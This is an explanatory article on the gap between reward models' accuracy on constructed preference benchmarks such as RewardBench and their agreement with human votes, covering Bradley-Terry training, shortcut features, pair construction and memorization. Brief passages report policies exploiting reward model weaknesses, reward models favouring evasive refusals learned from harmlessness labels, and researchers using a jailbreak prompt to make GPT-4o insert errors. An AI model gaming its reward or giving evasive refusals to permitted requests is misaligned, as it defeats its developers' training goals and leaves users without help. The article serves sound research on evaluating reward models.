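# Why reward models that ace synthetic preference data fail on human judgments

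## Reward models, preference labels and how agreement is measured

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, and training takes far more judgments than people can supply. They collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and then use it to score new answers during training. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

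Language models now write nearly all of the answers in preference comparisons and do much of the judging. Reward models that pick the intended answer in over 90% of test pairs built this way often agree with human votes only 55 to 70% of the time.

### What a reward model is for

The policy is the language model that researchers want to improve. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the distance between the new policy and the one it started from limits how much the policy changes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without this penalty the policy may drift and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

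Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". DPO needs no reward model during training, but developers can use one beforehand to rank a batch of answers and choose which to pair. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways to select training data with reward models.

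In best-of-N, an even simpler method, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. The policy does not change, though in a variant called rejection sampling the developer then fine-tunes it on the selected answers.

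### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and no law of nature. For training, each pair contributes a loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the labeller made:

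loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3, the difference is 0.8, so the preference probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. Because the probability depends only on the difference, scores of 102.1 and 101.3 would also give 0.69, and a single score has no meaning without another to compare it with.

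DPO uses the same loss but trains the policy directly. Under PPO's objective, the best policy gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so DPO can replace the reward scores in the loss with the scaled log-ratios.

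The loss does not take into account why a response was chosen. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer, which is more up to date, much longer and more careful in tone, but the vote does not record which of these differences mattered.

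In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues point out that fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose the features are correctness and length, and the chosen answer in every training pair beats the rejected one by one unit on both. A model with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length scores the chosen answer 2 points higher in every pair, and so does a model with 0 on correctness and 2 on length. Both have a loss of about 0.13, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. On a test pair where one answer is one unit more correct but one unit shorter, the first model scores that answer 2 points higher and the second scores it 2 points lower. Ordinary training that starts from zero would raise both weights equally, so the resulting model would give the two answers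 in that pair the same score.

A shortcut is a feature, such as length, that predicts the label without being the reason for it. Real reward models use thousands of features that nobody has named, so their shortcuts are much harder to spot than in this toy case. DPO is no less prone to learning shortcuts, since it fits the same kind of loss to the same pairs.

### What can be synthetic

Preference data can be synthetic in three ways, because a machine can supply the prompts, the answers or the labels that mark which answer is better. Developers can generate prompts by giving a language model some seed questions and asking for variations. Models almost always write the answers, even when people label them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked model-written answers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI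 model whose training recipe became the template for RLHF. If model-written answers were enough to make a dataset synthetic, hardly any human preference data would exist. The gap between reward models' performance on synthetic data and on human judgments depends on where the label came from and whether someone arranged in advance for one answer to be worse.

A label can come from a person's vote, as in the South African example, or from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a judge model a Reddit post with two summaries, asked it to reason about their quality, and then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the better summary. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. Because the order of the summaries affected the result, they ran every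 pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A preference label can also follow from how the pair was built. Lambert's *Lecture 8* uses the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer samples one answer with the second sentence and one without it, and marks the lowercase answer as chosen. A few lines of code can check the label, so it costs nothing. Pairs built this way can also differ in ways the developer didn't intend. In a similar pair from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every sentence of a poem about a goldfish has to start with the letter g, and the version written without that rule was also the worse poem.

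The categories overlap in practice. For the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) told models to insert subtle errors into some of the answers. They then had two judge models check each answer and kept a label only where both agreed.

As Lambert notes, "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, and both answers in a pair may be right or both wrong. Constructed pairs usually have a clear fault in one answer, but pairs of answers from good chatbots often don't.

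### Why developers turned to model-made labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 principles for a model to apply instead. For each prompt, one model produced two answers. A second model received both in a multiple-choice question with a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The second model's probabilities for the two options became the label. They then trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

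The team had first checked whether models could pick the better of two answers. Models already did so well over 90% of the time on 221 pairs that the company's researchers had written earlier, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. On all 438 pairs, larger models reasoning step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Bai and colleagues turned to AI feedback partly for scale and partly for speed, since they could change the goal by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new human labels. They were also dissatisfied with the human data they had. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers only to pick the more harmless answer, and a refusal to engage is about as harmless as an answer can be. Bai and colleagues think this probably taught their reward models to favour evasive replies. Human labels depend on the instructions people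 were given as well as their preferences, so they too can mislead a reward model.

Lee and colleagues then compared AI and human labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. For the policy trained on human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%. When people compared the two policies with each other, the results did not differ significantly. The policy trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers rated harmless against 76% for the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67. These 2023 results cover only three tasks and small policies, so they don't show whether the same holds elsewhere, but they made a strong case for using the cheaper labels.

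The price difference has since widened. In the chapter on synthetic data, Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at under a cent. The Tülu preference mix, a widely used open training set, holds 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. At Lambert's prices, labelling them would cost at least $270,000 with humans and less than $2,700 with AI. Large laboratories still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. The evasive reward models at Anthropic suggest that this rule understates the bias in human labels.

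### How to count agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The metric ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 2.1 and 1.3 count the same as scores of 2.1 and 2.09.

Some newer benchmarks use one-in-four accuracy. For most of their prompts, Malik and colleagues set one chosen answer against three rejected ones, and the reward model must score the chosen answer highest, so random guessing gets 25%. Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine one-in-four accuracy. A reward model that beats each of three rejected answers 90% of the time could score anywhere from 70% to 90% on the one-in-four test, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts. A drop between a pairwise test and a one-in-four test can therefore come partly from the change in measure.

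Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. When a reward model is compared with a person whose vote counts as the right answer, raw agreement is the same as pairwise accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on those labels matched the votes of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors held out of training 69.6% of the time. A score of 70% here was therefore nearly as high as the agreement among people, although it looks poor beside 90% on a constructed test. Disagreement of that order limits how accurate any predictor can be.

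Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. Suppose two people each judge the same 100 pairs:

| | B picks the first answer | B picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A picks the first answer | 40 | 15 |
| A picks the second answer | 15 | 30 |

If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs of answers, their raw agreement is 0.70. If each picks the first answer 55% of the time, choosing at random at those rates would produce agreement on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

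Correcting for chance agreement matters most when raters favor one verdict heavily. Two raters who each pick the first answer 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of pairs and have a kappa of 0. If both raters pick each answer half the time, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 and 60% gives 0.20. Allowing ties, as the public voting site Arena does, adds a third verdict and changes how much agreement to expect by chance.

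Neither figure corrects for which pairs went into the test. When Lee and colleagues measured how well their judge model matched human labels on summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human rater expressed high confidence. This is reasonable for comparing judge prompts, but it leaves out the close calls, where agreement is hardest to get.

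## How far scores fall when human votes replace constructed tests

Most of the evidence for the gap comes from two tests published in 2024. RewardBench consists mainly of constructed pairs, while Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) includes a large set of human votes. Researchers have since run dozens of reward models on both, so each model's results can be compared across the two.

### What is in RewardBench

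Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement. They collected 2,985 pairs in four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's. In 100 of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the rejected one.
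- Chat Hard (456 pairs) is mostly trick questions. In 134 pairs the rejected answer responds to a slightly different instruction. In others, GPT-4 invented the similar instruction or wrote an unhelpful answer on purpose.
- Safety (740 pairs) has 490 requests that a model should refuse, where the rejected answer complies. The other 250 requests are harmless but contain alarming words, and there the rejected answer is the refusal.
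- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets working code against buggy versions in six programming languages, and human-written solutions to maths problems against wrong ones from a version of GPT-4.

For most of these pairs, the label follows from how the pair was built. The main exception is 105 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 had graded chatbots' answers from 1 to 10. Lambert and colleagues paired high-graded answers with lower-graded ones. The labels for another 290 pairs, all in Chat, depend on which of two models is stronger overall. RewardBench therefore mostly tests whether a reward model can detect a known fault, and only in small part whether it agrees with a judge model.

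The team also checked the labels by hand, except where the creators of a source dataset had already filtered it. Under the rules, checkers kept hard cases and dropped a pair if both answers were wrong. They threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench answers. One discarded pair came from a prompt that asked the model to play Tony Stark and skip the introduction. GPT-4 had given the higher grade to an answer that began by introducing the model as "Iron Man AI".

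The team kept some doubtful pairs. In one, the question is how often the word "Amazon" appears in a paragraph. The correct count is seven, but the chosen answer is two and the rejected answer is one.

The overall score is the average of the category scores, so the 358 Chat pairs count as much as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs.

The first RewardBench results already showed signs of the gap. Lambert and colleagues also ran the models on four older test sets, most of them labelled by people, and reported those results separately. Starling-RM-34B, which led the first leaderboard, averaged 84.0% over the four RewardBench categories and 71.4% on the older sets. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, a chat model whose DPO log-ratios served as reward scores, averaged 83.1% over the RewardBench categories and 52.8% on the older sets.

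### The human votes in PPE

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected to constructed pairs, arguing that deliberate errors differ from the ones models make by accident. During training, a reward model has to score ordinary answers, including their accidental errors. The researchers therefore took their labels from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a voting site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and either pick one or declare a tie.

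The team sampled 50,000 of these contests so that 20 models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then randomly selected 16,038 of the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people, who cast between two and three each on average. About 55% of the prompts were in English, and the rest were in more than 100 other languages.

Frick and colleagues chose popular, strong models and favoured those that had gone through RLHF, expecting their answers to be harder to tell apart. They also left ties out when they calculated accuracy, so every miss is on a pair where the voter had a preference. But each pair has only one vote, so a careless or unusual vote still counts as the right answer.

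### The same models on both tests

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports both scores for dozens of models. The table shows eight of the older reward models and, for comparison, GPT-4o used as a judge. Scores are percentages, and the drop is in percentage points.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE human votes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 64.2 | 30.9 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 62.4 | 32.6 |
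| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 52.3 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 63.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 64.2 | 29.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 29.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 21.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 62.8 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 86.7 | 67.7 | 19.0 |

Every model does much worse on human votes, and their ranking partly reverses. Starling-RM-34B is 14 points behind LDL-Reward on RewardBench but slightly ahead of it on votes. QRM-Gemma has the third-highest RewardBench score in the table but predicts people's choices barely better than chance. GPT-4o would come seventh of nine on RewardBench, yet it has the best score on votes. It may have an advantage because a judge model sees both answers together, while these reward models score each answer separately.

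The pattern holds beyond these eight. The paper also gives scores for 24 older reward models that return a single number. The 14 that score above 90% on RewardBench average 93.1% there, compared with 84.7% for the other ten, but they do no better on human votes, where they average 60.9% and the other ten average 61.1%. QRM-Gemma lowers the 14 models' average on the votes, but leaving it out raises that average only to 61.6%.

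Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlate positively with scores on other benchmarks overall. But they found no consistent improvement on those benchmarks as models went from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, the range in which reward model developers were competing.

### A rule that always picks the longer answer

Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of the human votes. Five of the 13 reward models they tested did worse, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 56.6%. With about 16,000 votes, the sampling error on a score is roughly 0.4 points, and somewhat more after excluding ties. Nemotron's half-point deficit could therefore be chance, but the Skywork model's three-point deficit is probably real.

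A reward model that is less accurate than a length rule on single pairs can still rank chatbots much better. Frick and colleagues used each method to rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the longest-answer baseline scored 0.34, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest accuracy of all, scored 0.95. Each chatbot has about 1,600 answers in the set, so a reward model's mistakes on single pairs can largely cancel out as long as they don't favour particular chatbots. A preference for length doesn't cancel out, because it always favours the chatbots that write the most.

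Version 0.2 of the Skywork model scores 63.6% in the table above, seven points more than the original version. But when Liu, Zeng and colleagues retested the original, it scored 60.3%. Since the model and the votes were nominally the same, 3.7 of the seven points probably come from how the two teams ran the test. Differences of this size are unusual, since eight other reward models appear in both papers and the scores for seven of them agree to within 0.3 points.

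The remaining 3.3 points separate two versions that the same team tested, so a change in training is the most likely cause. But moving to version 0.2 raised the score of the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B only from 62.1% to 62.2%. Neither the data nor the test settings alone explain the jump, and a difference of three or four points between papers may have little to do with the models themselves.

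### Has the gap narrowed?

The drop has shrunk for the best public reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, was trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected together. Its main 8-billion-parameter version scores 96.4% on RewardBench and 77.3% on the PPE votes, a drop of 19 points, compared with 31 for INF-ORM. An experimental version with additional training pairs scores 97.8% and 79.8%, a drop of 18 points. The smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicts votes slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM (65.3% against 64.2%), although it scores ten points lower on RewardBench.

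The new training data can't be the whole reason for the top scores. Another 8-billion-parameter model in the family, built on Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1, was trained on the same 26 million pairs and scores only 70.6% on the votes. Also, all 20 chatbots in the PPE set date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, so even a new score on it measures how well a reward model predicts people's choices between old answers.

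More recent work has not generally matched the Skywork result. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports both scores for three reference models. Anchor-Skywork gets 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on the PPE votes. Of the two models based on DeepSeek, the stronger gets 86.1% on RewardBench and 59.3% on the votes, and the weaker gets 81.7% and 57.6%. A small Llama model, trained for the same paper on MultiPref-8K with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, scored 44.7% on RewardBench, which is worse than guessing, and 55.6% on the votes. The weaker DeepSeek model beats it by 37 points on RewardBench but by only two points on the votes.

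Many 2026 papers instead test on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which human annotators also explained their choices. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes the current version of the HelpSteer3 validation set as 1,287 pairs scored by pairwise accuracy. Most models in these papers are generative reward models, which write a critique of the two answers before naming the better one.

In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter reward model that votes five times on each pair scores 91.1% on the constructed pairs in RewardBench's Chat category and 68.7% on the human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. It scores 69.3% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, so constructed pairs can be about as difficult as human-labelled ones when designed to be. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a higher HelpSteer3 score of 75.6% for one version of its model.

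Scores in the 70s on HelpSteer3 may partly reflect training on judgments from its annotators. EnGRICH takes 12,000 of its 60,000 training examples from HelpSteer3, whereas a reward model tested on PPE may never have been trained on votes from the site that PPE's votes come from.

Some of this agreement may not rest on good reasons, since a model that chooses between two answers can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the critiques that generative models wrote on HelpSteer3 with those written by the annotators. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model called RM-R1. A critique can differ from the annotator's and still be sound, so these figures probably overstate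 the problem, but they suggest that some verdicts counted as agreement have little to do with what the annotator cared about.

Proprietary reward models may be further ahead. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public and a proprietary one on arena prompts where the human voter had picked a clear winner:

- On 195 coding pairs, the public model matched 57.3% of votes and the proprietary one 73.9%.
- On 120 maths pairs, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%.
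- On 200 miscellaneous pairs, they were 65.5% and 71.5%.
- On 376 generic pairs, they were 59.6% and 74.2%.

Weighted by the number of pairs, the public model averages about 62% and the proprietary one about 75%. The samples are small, so the proprietary model's maths score has a sampling error of about three points. The proprietary model may also have been trained on similar votes, which would make the test easier for it. Both models did best on maths, where one answer is more often plainly right. GPT-4o also did better on maths in PPE, scoring 72.6% on maths prompts and 67.7% overall.

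The gap is smaller than it was in 2024, but the best public models still score 18 or 19 points lower on the PPE votes than on RewardBench, and many newer ones drop by more than 20.

### Scores that cannot be compared directly

Guessing scores 50% on RewardBench, the PPE votes and HelpSteer3, where the model picks the better of two responses, but only 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where it picks the best of four. INF-ORM's 41.9% on RewardBench 2's precise-instruction section is therefore well above chance, though it would be below chance on a test with pairs.

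A rough correction for chance, on the same principle as kappa, divides the points a model scores above chance by the most it could score above chance. This gives INF-ORM 0.90 on RewardBench and 0.28 on the PPE votes. Its overall score of 76.5% on RewardBench 2 becomes about 0.69 if every question is treated as having four answers, though some parts of that test do not. On this scale, INF-ORM scores about 0.2 lower on the harder constructed test than on RewardBench, and about 0.6 lower on the human votes. The correction treats 100% as attainable on every test, which is doubtful for human votes.

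Test names cause trouble as well:

- A RewardBench score may cover all four categories or just one, such as Chat. The overall scores on the first leaderboard in 2024 also included the older test sets as a fifth part, which lowered most of them.
- EnGRICH averages five sections of RewardBench 2, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues average six.
- PPE has a second part, PPE Correctness, which uses questions with checkable answers and no votes. *Judging in Latent Space* has a column headed "PPE" in its results on instruction following, so those figures are probably not agreement with voters.

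### Four possible explanations

The gap has four main explanations, and more than one may be right. Constructed pairs may be too easy, because the rejected answer often has an obvious fault. The language models that label much of the training data may have their own preferences, which reward models may learn. Human votes may be so inconsistent that no predictor could match them 95% of the time. Finally, developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, in ways that do not carry over to other tests.

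## First explanation: the constructed pairs are easy to tell apart

If the worse answers in constructed pairs have obvious faults, a reward model can score above 90% on those pairs by spotting the faults and still do badly on Arena votes, where the answers usually don't have them.

This is why Frick and colleagues built PPE from ordinary answers. They object both to pairs made by changing the prompt to force a mistake and to pairs made by damaging a good answer.

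In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object to taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, which developers do to save money. A reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style. Their example is three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48 with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score only fell to 4.47. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference amounts to only a 50.2% preference for the correct answer. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

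### How developers build pairs, and the traces they leave

The strong-against-weak method needs no judge. In *CodePMP*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated descriptions of code from GitHub and had two coding models write a program for each. They always marked the 6.7-billion-parameter model's program as chosen and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's as rejected. They did not run the programs to check the labels, so some of the rejected ones probably work. The chosen and rejected programs have similar average lengths, so a reward model can't separate them simply by length, but it could still learn to recognize the larger model's coding style.

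Even so, reward models learned something useful from the pairs. Yu and colleagues trained reward models on them first and then fine-tuned on reasoning problems. On held-out pairs of maths solutions, the first stage raised accuracy from 72.3% to 81.9% for a small reward model and from 87.8% to 92.7% for a larger one. Recognising a coding model's habits is unlikely to help much with maths, so the reward models must have learned more than a shortcut. But maths problems have right answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well the reward models judge what people prefer.

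A second method is to ask a model to make an answer worse. In *RMBOOST* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a model writes one answer, the developer decides whether the next should be better or worse, and the model edits the first answer to match. The instructions name qualities to change, such as coverage or accuracy. Choosing the label before the edit makes it more reliable than a judge's verdict, but the edited answer no longer comes from the distribution of answers the model would normally write.

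Shen and colleagues express this cost as a weight. Leaving out terms that cancel, it is:

weight = P(second answer | prompt, first answer, label, editing instructions) / P(second answer | prompt)

Suppose a model is 20 times more likely to write a certain bad summary when told to spoil a good one than when told to summarise. Training on the constructed pairs then counts that summary 20 times as heavily as training on natural pairs would. Shen and colleagues argue that the method helps when these weights stay close to 1 and the labels are much cleaner. The average score on a test set built this way also gives extra weight to mistakes that models rarely make on their own.

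Developers can also change the prompt. In RLCD, which Shen and colleagues describe, a model answers one prompt that encourages a quality and another that discourages it, and the answer to the first prompt is labeled as better. The prompts usually target a single quality, such as helpfulness, so the answers differ in only a few ways. In some RewardBench pairs, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different instruction. That answer can be good in itself, so a reward model can't reject it without using the prompt. But in the easier cases, it may be enough to check whether the answer repeats the prompt's main words.

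Other developers generate several answers, score them all and pair the highest with the lowest. Shen and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored answers per prompt, and kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 1.5. By their counts, this excluded about 35% of the prompts. They split the remaining pairs into training and test sets, so neither set includes pairs with closer scores.

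Pairs with narrower gaps are better even for training. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got the best policies from pairs whose scores differed by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 9. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Models trained on this tenth beat those trained on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, across one human-labelled and three synthetic datasets.

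The loss function helps to explain why. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen answer is already three points ahead. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training, but each one still counts fully toward benchmark accuracy.

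Developers often also discard pairs on which judge models disagree. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and half are close calls, and three independent judges each pick the better answer in 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones. All three will agree on 86% of the clear pairs but only 28% of the close ones, so keeping only the unanimous pairs cuts the share of close calls from a half to a quarter. A reward model that matches the label on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones would score 77.5% before the filtering and 86% after it. Real judges are not independent, so the filter would remove fewer close calls than this, and some of the close calls it kept would reflect tastes the judges share.

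*UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for surface features that predict the label in RewardBench 2. Length and formatting dominated the features associated with rejected answers in the Focus section, and length also predicted the label in the Ties section. In the precise-instruction section, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, although the search could have missed features it had no way to express. The reward model INF-ORM scored much lower on this section than on the benchmark as a whole. That fits the idea that reward models depend on surface features, but checking exact instructions may also be hard for them.

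### One shortcut, two scores

If a shortcut matches the label in 90% of constructed pairs and 55% of human-voted pairs, a reward model that uses nothing else will score 90% on one test and 55% on the other, although it does the same thing on both. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which 80% of the winning answers are longer, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

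A shortcut can also override a useful cue that the reward model has learned. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the model learns a score difference of about ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 points, for a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of training pairs. Suppose it also learns a useful cue that matches the label in 70% of pairs, both synthetic and human-voted, and that the two cues make their mistakes independently. The useful cue adds only ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 points, so the shortcut determines the model's choice whenever the two conflict. The model therefore agrees with 55% of human votes, the same as the shortcut alone, when the useful cue alone would agree with 70%. If the model had trained on human-voted pairs, the shortcut would have added only 0.2 points and the model would have scored 70%.

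This could explain why the older reward models that scored above 90% on RewardBench did no better on human votes than the rest. Their extra points may have come from cues that help little in predicting human votes. But tuning the models to the benchmark would produce the same pattern.

### The same content in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues built a benchmark, RM-Bench, to separate content from style. It has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong. The main exception is harmful requests, where a Llama model without safety training wrote the rejected answers. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. For code and maths, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, so those errors are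 natural.

They then made three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. RM-Bench groups them by which answer has the richer style:

| Reward model | Right answer is richer (Easy) | Same style (Normal) | Wrong answer is richer (Hard) |
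|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models tested, but its accuracy falls by 42 points from Easy to Hard, although the underlying content is the same. A Hard score below 50% means style outweighed content in more than half of the comparisons. The Skywork model's lowest Hard scores were in maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%). SOLAR, a chat model that the team used as a reward model, has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong answer has the richer style.

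The Normal column, which holds style equal, is the most relevant to the gap. The Skywork model scores 74.7% there, compared with 92.5% on RewardBench. The control is imperfect because the detailed wrong answers in the chat section average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones average 351. This slightly disadvantages reward models that favour longer answers, even when the styles match.

The Hard column shows how sensitive a reward model is to style, but it doesn't measure agreement with people. Human voters tend to like longer answers too, so a reward model that scores them higher could do badly on Hard comparisons and still predict human votes reasonably well.

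### Human-labelled data contains shortcuts too

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found shortcuts in reward models trained only on human preferences. They used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 models. Their subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and for each message, a single model wrote all the answers.

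Their measure, counterfactual memorization, shows how much a reward model depends on having seen a particular pair:

memorization = P(correct choice, pair in training data) − P(correct choice, pair held out)

The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and missing from five. They split the data by person, so that a reward model could not learn someone's tastes from that person's other votes. A pair's memorization is how much more probability the reward models give the chosen answer when they have trained on that pair. If they give it 95% after training on the pair and 40% otherwise, the memorization is 0.55. A value near zero could mean that the models always get the pair right or always get it wrong, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

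Next, they used language models to annotate the answers with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether the answer complied with the request. They added information about the users and the models, and trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from the differences between its two answers. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

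In both datasets, reward models used their capacity on easy pairs. The more strongly people preferred the chosen answer, the better the models did on that pair after training on it. On held-out pairs in PRISM, the strength of the preference made almost no difference except at the extremes, so the models were memorising clear cases without learning to recognise new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorise subtle or controversial ones. In PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may have encouraged the models to memorise clear cases. The Community Alignment models never received that information directly, but the result was similar.

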